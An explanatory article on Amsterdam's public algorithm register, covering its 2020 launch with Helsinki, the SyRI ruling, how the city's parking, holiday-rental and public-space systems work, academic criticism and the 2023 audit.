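# Amsterdam's public algorithm register, from its 2020 launch with Helsinki to the Dutch national register

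## Why Amsterdam and Helsinki opened their registers in September 2020

An algorithm register is a public list of the algorithms an authority uses, with one entry per system and the same fields in every entry. Amsterdam and Helsinki each opened one as a website on 28 September 2020. Both cities worked with Saidot, a Finnish company that makes software for documenting AI systems. Amsterdam named its site the Algorithm Register, while Helsinki called its own an AI register. The idea spread. *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena, 2024) counted 79 public lists of government algorithms worldwide, including some still under construction and a few that had gone offline.

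Residents had no practical way of knowing which algorithms affected them. Someone who gets a parking fine has no particular reason to suspect that software played a part in it. The same person may encounter several systems within a few years. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena give the example of a Chilean family that uses an official chatbot to look for a school and gets a place through an assignment algorithm. Another system may later assess whether the family's child is at risk of dropping out.

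Laws on access to government information are of limited help because people do not request documentation for a system they have never heard of. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena distinguish reactive transparency, where an authority answers requests, from proactive transparency, where it publishes information routinely. A register is an attempt at proactive transparency.

### The SyRI ruling

The Netherlands had just been through a court case over SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), a legal instrument the national government used to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. The state kept the system's workings secret. Municipalities, the benefits agencies, the tax administration and a few other bodies could form an alliance and ask the Minister of Social Affairs to apply SyRI. A processing body then linked their files under pseudonyms. Analysts at the labour inspectorate examined the decrypted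 data, and the minister sent the alliance a "risk report" on each person who seemed worth investigating.

During the case, the state explained the risk model in outline. Each indicator carried points, with more for indicators that were less likely to occur, and a total below a preset cut-off produced no hit. One example was a bank balance that had grown exponentially within a year. The authorities did not tell people that they were the subject of a risk report. People could find out by asking, but again they would have needed some reason to ask.

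On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court (2020) held that the SyRI legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and declared that it had no binding effect. The court accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify linking files to detect it. Its main objection was that outsiders could not check how SyRI worked. The legislation did not show which facts could justify a suspicion, what type of algorithm the model used, or how the inspectorate had validated it, and the judges did not have this information either. They found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report. They also criticised the wide range of data that could be used and the lack of independent review before a project began. The day after the judgment, Human Rights Watch (2020) stressed that the government had refused at the hearing to disclose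 meaningful information about how SyRI drew its inferences.

The state had applied SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and The Hague District Court saw a real risk of bias by income or immigration background. But the court said it could not assess whether the safeguards were enough to neutralise that risk without insight into the model. Some press coverage of the registers misreported this ruling. VentureBeat's *Amsterdam and Helsinki launch algorithm registries to bring transparency to public deployments* gave discrimination against immigrants and people in low-income households as the court's reason.

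SyRI had been set out in a statute since 2014, so its existence was public. The people it flagged lacked an explanation of how the system singled them out as suspicious. A register would help in a case like theirs only if its entries included that explanation as well as the system's name.

Work on Amsterdam's register began in late 2019, some months before the judgment, so the city did not start it in response to the ruling. The lawsuit dated from March 2018, and people may well have had it in mind, but the reasons officials gave at the launch were more general ones about openness and trust.

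### From purchasing conditions to a register

Amsterdam's register grew out of the digital agenda that the city had presented around 2017, according to Ger Baron, the city's chief technology officer, and Linda van de Fliert, the innovation officer responsible for the accompanying white paper. They told the technology news site Silicon Canals when the register launched that the agenda had set conditions for the algorithms the city was going to buy. Van de Fliert said that the city, having made demands of its suppliers, then wanted to be transparent itself and started on the register at the end of 2019.

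It is a little unclear when Amsterdam wrote the purchasing conditions. According to the post *Public procurement conditions for trustworthy AI and algorithmic systems*, the city began drafting them only in late 2019, with lawyers, procurement experts, suppliers and developers. The agenda probably stated the intention, and the contract text came later, at about the same time as the register. The two projects shared staff. An early draft of the terms, the City of Amsterdam's *Contractbepalingen in aanvulling op de AI*, belongs to a project called "Grip op algoritmes" (a grip on algorithms) and lists van de Fliert as the contact.

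The conditions matter here because a city can only publish what it knows, and it often buys its software from companies that regard the details as trade secrets. The terms deal with this by separating three things a supplier might have to provide:

- Technical transparency covers the inner workings, such as source code. Unless the software is open source, the city can demand this only for an audit or where it needs the information to explain a decision.
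- Procedural transparency covers the system's purpose, how the supplier developed it, what data went in, and what the supplier did about bias in those data. Every purchase requires it.
- Explainability means that the city can tell an individual which factors led to a result, and what would have had to be different for another result.

Procedural information is roughly what somebody would need to fill in a register entry, and one of its stated uses is informing the general public. A supplier can provide it without disclosing its code. By 2023 the city was presenting the register as part of a set with the procurement conditions, a governance framework and an audit framework (Prinsen, 2023, *Instruments for trustworthy Algorithmic Systems*).

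Helsinki's register, unlike Amsterdam's, listed mostly chatbots. Pasi Rautio, the city's project manager for data and AI, expected its use of AI to grow. He told Wray (2020), in *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems*, that wide use was "conditional on maintaining trust in the city's activities". The city aimed to keep that trust by being open about how it used AI.

Saidot supplied the software to both cities. Its founder and chief executive, Meeri Haataja, started the company because she was frustrated by how few practical ways there were to act on AI transparency (Nygren Modjeska, 2020, *AI registers*). The product consisted of a back-end platform where staff documented their systems, the register itself, and a public interface that Saidot hosted. It came with ready-made metadata models, or sets of fields, that an organisation could adapt while keeping its entries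 compatible with other versions, so neither city had to design a documentation format from scratch. Nygren Modjeska knew of no other vendor in the field at the time.

### The launch

The cities presented the registers at the Next Generation Internet Policy Summit, an online conference that the European Commission and the city of Amsterdam had helped to organise. Both sites were beta versions, and short ones. The Next Web (2020) reported three entries for Amsterdam:

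- an automated parking control system;
- a tool that analyses residents' reports of problems in public space, so that they reach the right department;
- an algorithm that estimates the probability that a holiday rental is illegal, to help enforcement staff decide which reports to look into first.

Helsinki's register listed five systems. Four were chatbots that recommended books or answered questions about pregnancy, health and parking, and the fifth managed the city library's stock.

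Baron told Silicon Canals that Amsterdam had picked systems that were very visible and affected everyone in the city. Van de Fliert added that they made a good mix because one had much of its code documented on the code-sharing site GitHub, while another ran on a supplier's software. That mix made the three systems a reasonable test of the format, though they weren't a representative sample of what the city ran. Baron acknowledged that the list was incomplete. He said the goal was to have every algorithm in the register, "even though we don't use thát many yet".

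The number of AI systems the two cities were using is unclear. DataEthics.eu's *Building Trustworthy AI in Cities With Public AI Registers* put the number of AI projects under way there at more than thirty. The registers' eight initial entries look like a thin start by comparison, though a project under way is not necessarily a system in use. The cities said they would add more during the autumn. By December, Amsterdam had added one, bringing its total to four, and Helsinki still had five.

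Each entry gave contact details for the person or team responsible for the system, and visitors could send feedback. Amsterdam wanted comments on both the register and the algorithms. Aik van Eemeren, who headed the city's public technology team, asked for suggestions on the beta version, and van de Fliert talked about starting a conversation about what residents wanted to know. Baron did not think everyone in Amsterdam would look at the register, but he thought the thousands of people in the city who worked in technology would understand it. He also thought publishing would be useful even if nobody read the register, because it "forces us to apply a certain level of hygiene in our code".

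### The white paper, and what counted as an algorithm

Van de Fliert, Rautio and Haataja set out the reasoning in a white paper, *Public AI Registers* (2020). According to the summary on Openresearch.amsterdam, they argue that people in a democracy can voice their opinion on what officials do with public authority, and should also be able to do so when a government automates those actions. Every citizen should therefore have understandable, current information about how algorithms affect their lives and on what grounds algorithmic decisions are made.

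The paper defines the register as a "standardised, searchable and archivable way" to record the decisions and assumptions behind an algorithm, from its development until the authority dismantles it. The register was meant to serve public debate, independent auditors, and individual citizens who want an explanation. The paper recommends eight headings for an entry, from purpose to explainability. Its three authors hoped the register would encourage democratic participation, and they urged other governments to adopt the idea, though one of them ran the company that sold the register software.

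The two cities used different criteria for what to list. According to The Batch's *Transparency for Smart Cities*, Amsterdam's definition covers any software that uses data analysis, statistics or self-learning to predict, decide or advise, so it includes plain statistical models as well as neural networks. The draft purchasing terms have nearly the same wording. Helsinki's register covered machine learning and also simpler programs that residents might consider AI even if experts would not, so it could include any kind of chatbot.

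Amsterdam's definition covers a great deal of municipal software, and the city had promised to list every system. But no rule required departments to register their systems, so the list depended on which departments came forward. "For now, government agencies are doing it voluntarily", Haataja told The Batch, to build and keep the trust of their citizens.

### Was it the first in the world?

Touria Meliani, Amsterdam's deputy mayor for digital affairs, announced "the world's first algorithm register" on Twitter (translated in *Amsterdam and Helsinki Launch Algorithm and AI Register*). Many outlets repeated the claim, but Wray wrote more cautiously that the registers were "thought to be" the first of their kind.

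New York had tried something related, though its effort does not contradict the claim. In 2017 it set up a task force to document and assess the city's automated decision systems. According to VentureBeat, members complained after the final report in 2019 that they had been unable to get information about the algorithms city agencies used.

France's Digital Republic Law of 2016, passed four years before Amsterdam launched its voluntary register, requires public bodies to publish online the rules of the main algorithms behind their decisions about individuals. The duty applies to authorities with more than 50 staff and local governments with more than 3,500 inhabitants, according to *Expliquer les algorithmes publics* (2023), a guide from Etalab, the French government's data team. But the law has large exceptions. The French tax authority's tool for targeting fraud checks is exempt because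 the law protects the secrecy of investigations, whereas Amsterdam included an algorithm for finding illegal rentals among its register's first three entries.

French authorities were slow to act on the law. Open Government Partnership's *Building Public Algorithm Registers* describes agencies struggling to comply, partly because nobody had told them how to draw up an inventory. Etalab started a working group on this in the summer of 2020, with the cities of Antibes and Lyon among its members, and issued guidance in February 2021. Antibes used that guidance to publish an inventory of seven algorithms, after Amsterdam and Helsinki had already opened their registers.

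The case of Nantes is less clear. The metropolitan authority adopted a data charter in 2019, according to Nantes Métropole (2025), and its commitments included publishing algorithms. Etalab lists an inventory from Nantes and another from the national employment agency, Pôle emploi, but gives no date for either. If either was online before 28 September 2020, the claim "first in the world" is wrong for public lists of algorithms. Amsterdam and Helsinki were probably still the first cities to open a dedicated website, written for residents, with a standard set of fields for every system.

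## What the first Amsterdam entries said and how the systems worked

An entry in the city register of 2020 opened with a short overview of the system. More detail followed under five headings. Gerwitz (2020), in *The Classification of Classifiers*, copied them down that December, along with the city's own description of each:

- Datasets: the main data sources behind the system, their content and how the city used them.
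- Data processing: the system's operational logic and models, including an architecture overview, source code and performance measurement.
- Non-discrimination: how the service promotes equality.
- Human oversight: what people do while the service is running.
- Risks: what could go wrong with the system or its use, and how the city manages this.

These headings match five of the eight things requested in the white paper. The overview covered purpose and impact, and the contact details partly provided accountability, since readers knew whom to write to. Explainability had no heading of its own, which was a notable gap so soon after the SyRI judgment.

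The first three systems now have entries in the national register, which uses different fields and offers machine-translated English versions. Amsterdam has left the "Considerations" field empty in all three. The entries no longer have a heading on non-discrimination, and none of them discusses the subject elsewhere.

Each entry also gives July 2022 as the begin date, but the systems can't have started then. The city register had first listed them nearly two years earlier, and the software for public-space reports had been running since August 2018, according to Sinders in *People think in problems*. The Algorithm Register's *Enforcement of Illegal Subletting* gives the same begin date for a housing model that Amsterdam never put into use. Perhaps the city drew up the entries in their new form in July 2022.

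### Sorting reports about public space

Amsterdam's residents can report rubbish, a dangerous traffic situation or a noisy café through an online system called SIA. They used to pick each report's category themselves from a long list, and a quarter of all reports ended up under "other". "People think in problems and not in governmental categories", Tamas Erkelens, the city's programme manager for data innovation, told Sinders. The city therefore built a model that reads the text of a report and picks one of more than sixty categories. The category determines which department gets the report.

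The Algorithm Register's *Reports public space* describes a method with two steps. The first is TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which gives every word in a report a weight. A word weighs more if it occurs often in this report, and less if many other reports contain it too. A common version of the formula is

weight = t × ln(N / n)

where t is the number of times the word occurs in the report, N is the number of reports in the collection, and n is the number of those that contain the word.

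Take an invented report, "Rubbish bags on the pavement", and a collection of 300,000 earlier reports, which is how many Amsterdam first used to train the model. With made-up counts for each word, the weights come out like this:

| Word | Earlier reports containing it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| the | 270,000 | 0.11 |
| on | 240,000 | 0.22 |
| rubbish | 30,000 | 2.30 |
| pavement | 15,000 | 3.00 |
| bags | 6,000 | 3.91 |

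The second step is logistic regression. Training sets a coefficient for every pair of word and category, and the software multiplies each word's weight by its coefficient and adds up the results. Suppose that for the category "waste" the coefficient is 0.8 for "rubbish", 0.3 for "bags" and zero for the other words. The total is then 0.8 × 2.30 + 0.3 × 3.91, or about 3.0. If "street furniture" gets 1.0 and "road surface" 0.5, and there are no other categories, the probability of "waste" is

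e^3.0 / (e^3.0 + e^1.0 + e^0.5) = 0.82

and the report goes to the waste department. A vaguer report, such as "It's a mess here again", might produce totals of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The most likely category would then have a probability of only 37%. Below 40%, the system passes the report to the city's Action Service Centre, where someone reads it and chooses the category. Staff also correct reports that reach the wrong department, and the city uses those corrections when it retrains the model.

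The city puts the model's performance at 0.88 on a measure called the F1 score, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision (of the reports that the software put in a category, the share that belong there) with recall (of the reports that belong there, the share that the software found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 100 reports are about street lighting, and the software files 90 reports under that category, 80 of them correctly, then precision is 0.89, recall is 0.80 and F1 is 0.84. Each category has its own score, so an overall figure requires averaging them. Amsterdam calls its figure "macro-weighted", which is ambiguous. A macro average counts every category equally, while a weighted average gives more weight to categories with many reports. A model that handles rubbish complaints well and rare complaints badly could score 0.88 on a weighted average and much lower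 on a macro average.

Even so, the entry is informative. It gives the method, the threshold for human review and a performance figure, and it lists more complicated methods that the city tried and found less accurate, including the language model BERT. The city does not publish the training reports, because people sometimes put personal details in the text, which seems a fair reason. The entry does not date the 0.88 figure or describe the test that produced it.

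The Algorithm Register also leaves out an audit. Erkelens told Sinders that a third party was auditing the algorithm, and that the audit considered outcomes for people in less privileged areas and for residents who don't speak Dutch. Language is an obvious weak point for a model that counts words, since a report in English would share few words with the Dutch reports in the training data. The register names a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and two other privacy documents, but doesn't include the auditors' findings.

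SIA is still in use. Its entry is the only one of the three with a performance figure, even though its mistakes do little harm, usually just delaying a report's arrival at the right department.

### Ranking reports of illegal holiday rentals

Amsterdam's executive board approved a trial of the holiday-rental model in February 2020, the month of the SyRI judgment. Residents may let their homes to tourists for up to 30 nights a year, to at most four people at a time, and must notify the city. Marnix Bolkestein, the head of housing supervision, hoped the model would make suspicious homes easier to find and leave more time for inspections. Dutch News' *Amsterdam trials algorithm to track down illegal holiday lets* reported that his staff were already analysing the same information by hand. The city announced that officials would prioritise addresses with an estimated chance of fraud above 50%,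 a threshold the current register entry doesn't mention.

In PONT Data&Privacy's *Amsterdam fights Airbnb with algorithm* (2020), the law firm SOLV found the plan very similar to SyRI and thought it uncertain whether the law allowed it. The firm read the SyRI judgment as requiring the authorities to tell people when a system had flagged them, even if no inspection followed. The register entry does not mention telling residents that their address received a score. Unlike SyRI, Amsterdam's model calculates a score only after somebody has reported an address, so the city could not use it to screen households that nobody had complained about.

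According to the Algorithm Register's *Enforcing illegal holiday rentals*, the process starts when a neighbour or a rental platform reports a home. The software combines the report with data from the population register, such as the occupants' dates of birth and when they moved in. It adds data from the buildings register, such as floor area, number of rooms and type of tenancy. A model trained on five years of earlier cases then estimates how likely the rental is to be illegal.

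The model is a random forest, which consists of many decision trees. A decision tree divides past cases into smaller and smaller groups, for example first by floor area and then by how long the occupants have lived there. A new case is sorted by the same criteria into one of the final groups, and the share of illegal rentals in that group is the tree's estimate. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of the cases and considers only a random selection of the variables at each split, so the trees' estimates can differ. The forest's score is the average of these estimates. If three trees gave 70%, 40% and 60%, the score would be 57%.

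A tree with too many layers can fit the old cases almost perfectly but do badly on new ones, which is called overfitting. Amsterdam's developers looked into how many layers they could allow, and grouped continuous values to keep the number of possible splits manageable. The entry doesn't give the number of layers or trees.

Nobody can read an average of many trees at a glance, so the city added SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method that divides a score among the variables that produced it. It is based on Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide the proceeds of joint work. Suppose the average score over all cases is 30%, and an address scores 70% because of just two variables, its floor area and the date when the occupants moved in. The floor area alone would bring the score to 40%, and the date alone would bring it to 50%.

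- If the floor area comes first, it adds 10 points and the date then adds 30.
- If the date comes first, it adds 20 points and the floor area then adds 20.

SHAP averages over both orders, so the floor area accounts for 15 points and the date for 25. Together they make up the 40-point difference between the average case and this one. With more variables, a variable's SHAP value is still the average change in the score when that variable is added, over all possible orders. It is negative when the variable makes an illegal rental look less likely.

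Staff see these contributions next to the score and can use them to spot a score that rests on something silly. But the contributions show only how the model calculated the score, and a model trained on skewed data would produce equally neat SHAP values. They also don't meet the definition of explainability in the city's purchasing terms, because SHAP does not directly show what would have had to be different for another result. The entry describes the explanation as something for employees and contains no promise of one for the resident.

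People still decide whether to take enforcement action. Staff first do a preliminary investigation and a field visit, and then discuss the file. The city acknowledges that the algorithm has "a substantial influence" on which reports staff deal with first. To keep employees from trusting the algorithm too much, the city appointed someone to monitor it, wrote work instructions and held workshops on the risks of algorithms.

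The entry lists the data in enough detail for an outsider to see that they include dates of birth and the occupants' names, but not nationality. Names can be a proxy for ethnic background, and the entry does not make clear whether the model uses them to make predictions or the software needs them only to match records. The city describes a pilot with extensive and continuous evaluation, but gives no accuracy figure or number of cases, and the field for impact assessments is empty.

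Dutch News reported that in early 2020 the city had to withdraw €400,000 in holiday-rental fines because the highest court had found them unlawful. Some of those cases presumably fell within the five years of training data. The entry does not specify whether the developers counted them as illegal rentals, removed them or did something else.

The city now marks the system as out of use but gives no date or reason. The entry last changed on 10 September 2025, but the model may well have stopped long before. On the same day, the city edited the entries for its illegal-subletting model, whose development had been on hold "for quite some time", and a tool to detect illegal passenger boats, both of which are also out of use. The three edits appear to be part of a clean-up of the register.

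Gemeente Amsterdam's *Advies van de bezwaarschriftencommissie* (2023), an opinion by the city's objections committee, contains some older evidence on how the city prioritised holiday rental cases. In April 2022 someone asked the city for documents on holiday rentals, including its policy on which cases to handle first. The city replied on 8 July that it had found no documents on such a policy. Enforcement staff confirmed that they acted on reports as they came in, depending partly on how many inspectors were available. The applicant did not believe this, given the thousands of Amsterdam listings on Airbnb, but the committee saw no reason to doubt it.

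The opinion does not mention the algorithm, and a search for policy documents could have missed a pilot. But staff who handle reports in order of arrival don't need a model that only ranks them. Most likely the trial had ended by July 2022, or had never led to routine use. The entry gives that same month as the begin date. It is unclear why the city gave up on the model. In the same period, the city was also working on a web scraper for rental platforms, and the committee's list of documents includes a meeting about the scraper on 28 September 2020, the day the register opened.

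### Fining parked cars

The parking system is very much in use. The Algorithm Register's *Tax enforcement*, which the city last revised on 13 July 2026, describes how a scan turns into a fine:

1. A car with cameras drives past the city's official parking spaces, more than 190,000 in all. Software finds the number plate in the image, adjusts the picture and identifies the characters. It also blurs bystanders and other plates.
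2. The system sends the plate number to the National Parking Register, a database of parking rights run by the vehicle authority RDW. An algorithm there checks whether the car has a right to park at that place and time.
3. If it does, the system deletes the scan within 48 hours. If it doesn't, an employee of the parking company P1 looks at the photographs, checks the plate number and considers whether there is a special situation, such as a driver unloading or waiting at a traffic light.
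4. In case of doubt, an inspector goes to look at the car.
5. If there is no valid reason, the municipal tax authority looks up the owner and sends the fine, which is legally an additional tax assessment. The owner can view the photographs online and has six weeks to object.

This entry lists three assessments: a short privacy scan, a DPIA and an "ethical guide", with a link to the guide. The city rates the system "low risk". It sees the main risk as the system misreading a plate and the inspector missing the error, so that someone is wrongly fined.

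The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, takes scan cars much more seriously. Its April 2026 report, *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving*, estimates that they lead to between 3 and 5 million fines a year in the Netherlands and that more than 10% of these are wrong. The authority extrapolated these national figures from a survey of a small group of unnamed municipalities, so they give no error rate for Amsterdam.

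Its central argument is that software can read plates very accurately and still produce many wrong fines. On average in the survey, 1,000 scans led to 11 fines and two objections, one of them successful. The authority assumes that one more of the 11 fines was wrong but that the owner didn't object. Two errors in 1,000 scans is a false positive rate of 0.2%, which sounds excellent. But at 370 million scans a year it comes to roughly 750,000 wrong fines. The authority therefore prefers a measure called the false discovery rate:

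wrong fines / (wrong fines + correct fines)

It puts this at 15% in its example, although two out of 11 is 18%, so some of the numbers are rounded. The second error is also an assumption, which only a follow-up check on people who had not objected could confirm. The 10% figure is better supported, because it roughly matches the share of fines that municipalities themselves withdrew after an objection.

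Most of the errors that Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes have little to do with reading plates. A passing camera may not pick up that someone is unloading or has a disabled parking card behind the windscreen. The database may not show the card either, because it belongs to a person and isn't linked to a plate by default. Scan cars pass often and fines arrive by post days later, so a driver can get several before learning of the first. One resident who had reported a new plate number got nine wrong fines and a wheel clamp because the municipality had not stored the change properly.

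The authority goes beyond its evidence in one place, where it concludes that scan cars have sharply increased the share of wrong fines. It had acknowledged earlier that its data did not allow a comparison with enforcement without scan cars.

Amsterdam may do better than average. Four of the nine municipalities in the survey reviewed the images entirely remotely, while Amsterdam describes a mixed procedure with an inspector available for doubtful cases. But the authority, citing the local broadcaster AT5, puts the pace of the desk work at dozens of images a minute. The city also upholds 66% of objections to scan-car fines, according to figures from the public broadcaster NOS in LINDA.'s *Aanvechten parkeerboete scanauto werkt*. Most people who get a fine don't object, so the share of all fines that are wrong must be much lower. The city could settle the question by adding the yearly numbers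 of fines, objections and withdrawn fines to its entry.

"Low risk" reasonably describes what happens to the average parked car, which the system scans without keeping the data, but it is much less convincing for people who get a fine. The city kept the phrase in its July 2026 revision, three months after the authority's report, and the risk section still covers only misread plates.

The authority also looked at whether drivers could find out about the software. It counted at least 40 municipalities with scan cars, only 15 of which had listed them in the national register, and announced a check of all municipalities for 1 July 2026. Amsterdam already had an entry by then, and Algorithm Register's *Fiscal enforcement* preserves a version from September 2025. But in January 2025 none of the municipalities surveyed mentioned the scan car in the fine itself. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests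 that the fine should explain the software's role and refer to a fuller description.

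## Criticism of what the register left out, 2020 to 2025

Amsterdam opened its register with systems for parking, holiday rentals and reports about public space. Within a year, academics were arguing over whether this selection was misleading or a promising start.

### Floridi's case for the registers

Within a month of the launch, the philosopher Luciano Floridi praised the two registers in *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service* for presenting AI as something ordinary. He thought that speculation about robots and superintelligence distracted people from the software that cities used for things like parking and maintenance. In his view, software with enough data, statistics and computing power can solve problems without being intelligent, even where a person would need intelligence. A city could therefore treat AI much like a utility such as gas or water, under the rules that already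 governed its other services.

Floridi also expected cities to learn from each other by comparing which AI worked, when and for whom, which would save them a lot of trial and error. He admitted that eight entries were not many, but the cities planned to list all their AI services, and he thought it would be easy to add more.

His boldest claim was that it "does not matter whether anyone actually will check the registers", because the possibility that someone is watching is enough to improve decisions about what AI should and should not do. Baron, Amsterdam's chief technology officer, had said much the same about hygiene in the city's code. This may well work for systems that officials expect to publish. But departments decided for themselves whether to register anything, so a department with an embarrassing system could avoid scrutiny by not registering it.

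Floridi did not think openness alone would create trust. He wanted feedback to have "some real teeth" and residents to help design a service from the planning stage. The registers only invited comments on systems the cities had already chosen.

### Cath and Jansen's reply

Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen, who had both done doctoral fieldwork in the Netherlands, replied to Floridi in *Dutch Comfort* (2021). They called the registers a laudable first step, but thought Floridi had judged them by what they were meant to achieve and ignored what was missing.

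The two registers had only eight entries between them, and none concerned policing or welfare, where algorithms had often been implicated in discrimination. The omission was conspicuous in 2021 because the Dutch government had just resigned over a scandal in which the tax office, relying on automated systems, wrongly accused thousands of families of benefits fraud. Cath and Jansen doubted that a system like SyRI would ever have appeared in Amsterdam's register, because the state had been so secretive about it. Even if it had, residents of the other cities where the authorities tried SyRI would have learned nothing.

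The register also covered only the municipality's own systems. It described the city's scan cars but not the scanning vehicles that companies operated in Amsterdam. An entry added after the launch described a camera system for monitoring crowds, but not the facial recognition that the police were testing at the same locations. The city also bought data from companies that used algorithms in public space, and shared data with them. Cath and Jansen thought a register with these gaps would probably increase the imbalance in knowledge between the city and its residents. They called the praise for the register "ethics theater", by analogy with security measures that look reassuring but provide little protection.

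This is a good objection for pedestrians, who have no reason to care which organisation owns a camera. It is weaker as a criticism of the city, which may not have been free to publish details of police systems, although it could have told readers that the police were running trials in the same place.

Cath and Jansen also raised an objection that adding more entries would not have answered. They saw a "just do it" culture in Dutch government, in which authorities built and used a system first and accounted for it later. Systems were registered only at the end, too late for a public discussion of whether the city needed them at all. Floridi assumed that AI would help to manage complex cities, while Cath and Jansen thought it was rarely the right way to deliver public services. Neither article compares the benefits and drawbacks of particular systems, so this part of the dispute is mostly a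 difference in political judgment.

They also doubted the value of public scrutiny. Activists, researchers and journalists had been investigating government algorithms since long before the register existed, usually with little money, but exposure often failed to hold anyone to account, and the SyRI claimants had to go to court to win.

Cath and Jansen overstate their case in places. They describe the entries as largely uncontentious, yet one of Amsterdam's first three was a model that scored homes for enforcement, and lawyers had already compared it to SyRI. Floridi had also raised accountability and early participation himself. They plainly disagreed with him about how the list would develop. He expected it to grow until it covered everything, while they thought the most sensitive systems were unlikely ever to appear.

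### The entries that left the homepage

Between January and August 2021, while Cath and Jansen were writing and publishing their commentary, Amsterdam removed two entries from the register's homepage, which briefly shortened the list. One was the one-and-a-half-metre monitor, the crowd system mentioned above, which the city was trying out for physical distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its page stayed online, but visitors could no longer find it from the homepage. Cath and Jansen could not find out why the entries were removed.

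They describe the monitor as both object detection and gait recognition, which means identifying people by how they walk. Software that measures the distance between people has to find them in an image but doesn't need to identify them, so "object detection" is probably the better description. A prominent register entry would have helped clear up this kind of confusion.

Perhaps the trial had simply ended. But the city's white paper had described the register as an archivable record, and even after the city has switched off a camera system, residents may want to know what it did. The national register has an "out of use" status, which lets an authority keep an entry without suggesting that the system is still running.

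### What Amsterdam has listed since

By April 2026, the Municipality of Amsterdam had 61 entries in the national register. Nearly three-quarters were in use, 11 were out of use and the rest were in development. Many were as dull as Floridi could have wished, such as software that locates lampposts or models groundwater. Others were the kind of system that Cath and Jansen had not expected to see:

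- Smart Check, which helped staff decide whether to investigate an application for welfare benefits, and is now out of use;
- a calculation that deducts other income from social assistance benefits;
- an application form for a benefit called Bbz, with a decision tree that can award the benefit automatically or send the application to an employee for investigation;
- DIAfragma, which combines information about low-income households for the poverty reduction department;
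- RNI Face scan, which compares faces when people register with the city, to prevent someone from using a look-alike's identity.

Cath and Jansen were wrong about welfare but have so far been right about the police, at least for Amsterdam's list. All 61 entries belong to the municipality, although a few concern public order, including dashboards on area bans and demonstrations. The national register groups entries by organisation, so a police system would appear under the police's own name. Companies do not publish there. A resident still cannot look up a square and find every system operating there.

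The entries for systems in development partly address the criticism about timing. One describes a tool that uses generative AI to summarise opinions on legal objections, and residents could in principle object before city lawyers start to rely on it. But the city can still build a system before publishing its entry.

The field for impact assessments was also empty in 33 of the 61 entries. That may be reasonable for a system that deals with lampposts, but 11 of the 32 entries the city had categorised as "impactful algorithms" named no assessment either. Six of these 11 systems were out of use, while the other five included the face comparison tool and image recognition for an advertising tax. Somebody may have assessed these systems without recording it in the register, but a reader cannot tell.

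Smart Check's entry is better than most in this respect. It lists a DPIA, an IAMA (an assessment of the effects on human rights) and the city's ethical guide. The English translation is much less helpful. It describes a tool for deciding whether "a life support application is research-worthy", so someone searching for "welfare" would miss it.

The city abandoned Smart Check because the risk of discrimination was too high, according to Bagchi's study for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten* (2025). The city kept the entry afterwards, which was an improvement on 2021. Amsterdam's list gives 10 September 2025 as the date of the entry's last edit but no date of first publication, so readers cannot tell from it whether the city registered Smart Check before its pilot, when publicity would have mattered most.

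Outsiders were asking questions early. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom examining welfare-fraud algorithms across Europe, sent Amsterdam a public records request in January 2023. In February, the digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart saw the city's plan to have an algorithm evaluate every welfare applicant. He recalls in the Pulitzer Center's *The story behind Amsterdam's abandoned efforts to use AI to detect welfare fraud* that he nearly fell off his chair.

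### The 2023 audit

Gaps in a register may be unintentional, because a city may not know every algorithm its departments use. In October 2020, *Opening a Window on Government AI*, in Strategic Finance, reported that Amsterdam had promised a complete register. Three years later, the Rekenkamer Metropool Amsterdam, the audit office for the Amsterdam area, was still advising the city to get a better overview of the algorithms it used.

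The auditors examined the city's framework for managing algorithms and how it had worked for three algorithms. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), the executive board's reply of 10 October, goes through their five recommendations. One was to settle on a single definition of an algorithm. The register had started with a broad definition in 2020, but evidently the organisation still lacked a common one. Without one, two departments using the same software could reasonably disagree about whether to list it. The auditors also told the city to add missing systems to the register, improve the quality of the entries, and be open about the part algorithms play in decisions.

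The board was encouraged by a finding that the framework adequately covered 49 of 61 relevant risks, or about 80%. That figure doesn't measure whether staff follow the framework. According to Gemeente.nu's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt voor AI en algoritmerisico's*, the auditors concluded that Amsterdam still paid little attention to fairness, either in the framework or in practice.

The auditors also had a constitutional complaint. Bagchi recounts that the city's political leaders were not making the difficult decisions about whether to use particular algorithms, though the auditors considered these decisions political. Cath and Jansen had raised a similar objection. A council can hardly debate whether the city should use a system if even the executive board has not decided.

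The board accepted all five recommendations, though it called a ban on algorithms undesirable and unnecessary. It promised to:

- revise the procedure that leads from the first assessment of an algorithm to its entry in the register;
- have the board itself approve high-risk algorithms;
- discuss with the council how far the city could rule out bias;
- carry out seven measures, already announced, to make the register more accessible and better known.

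The auditors had also recommended telling people personally when the city used their data. This could help residents who have never heard of the register or don't know which entry concerns them. The board agreed to build this notification into new algorithms as far as possible. For existing ones, it promised only a case-by-case analysis by the end of 2024, subject to the work involved, the budget and technical feasibility.

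### Why departments found listing hard

Researchers at a local university also looked at how to map the algorithms in Amsterdam's departments. Their first insights were mainly organisational, according to the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Algorithm register municipality of Amsterdam*. Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet (2023), in *AI Registers for Public Organizations*, a talk given that October, show what such organisational work involves. Martijn van Vliet, who worked for the Dutch police, had studied six organisations within the Dutch government and divided the process into six steps:

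1. The organisation makes an inventory of what it has, which depends partly on its size.
2. It classifies each system by risk, considering the effect on citizens and the role of data.
3. It collects the documentation internally.
4. Someone reviews the text, rewrites it for the intended readers and considers whether any details would help people game the system.
5. The organisation publishes the entry on its own site or in the national register.
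6. It keeps the entry up to date until the algorithm reaches the end of its life.

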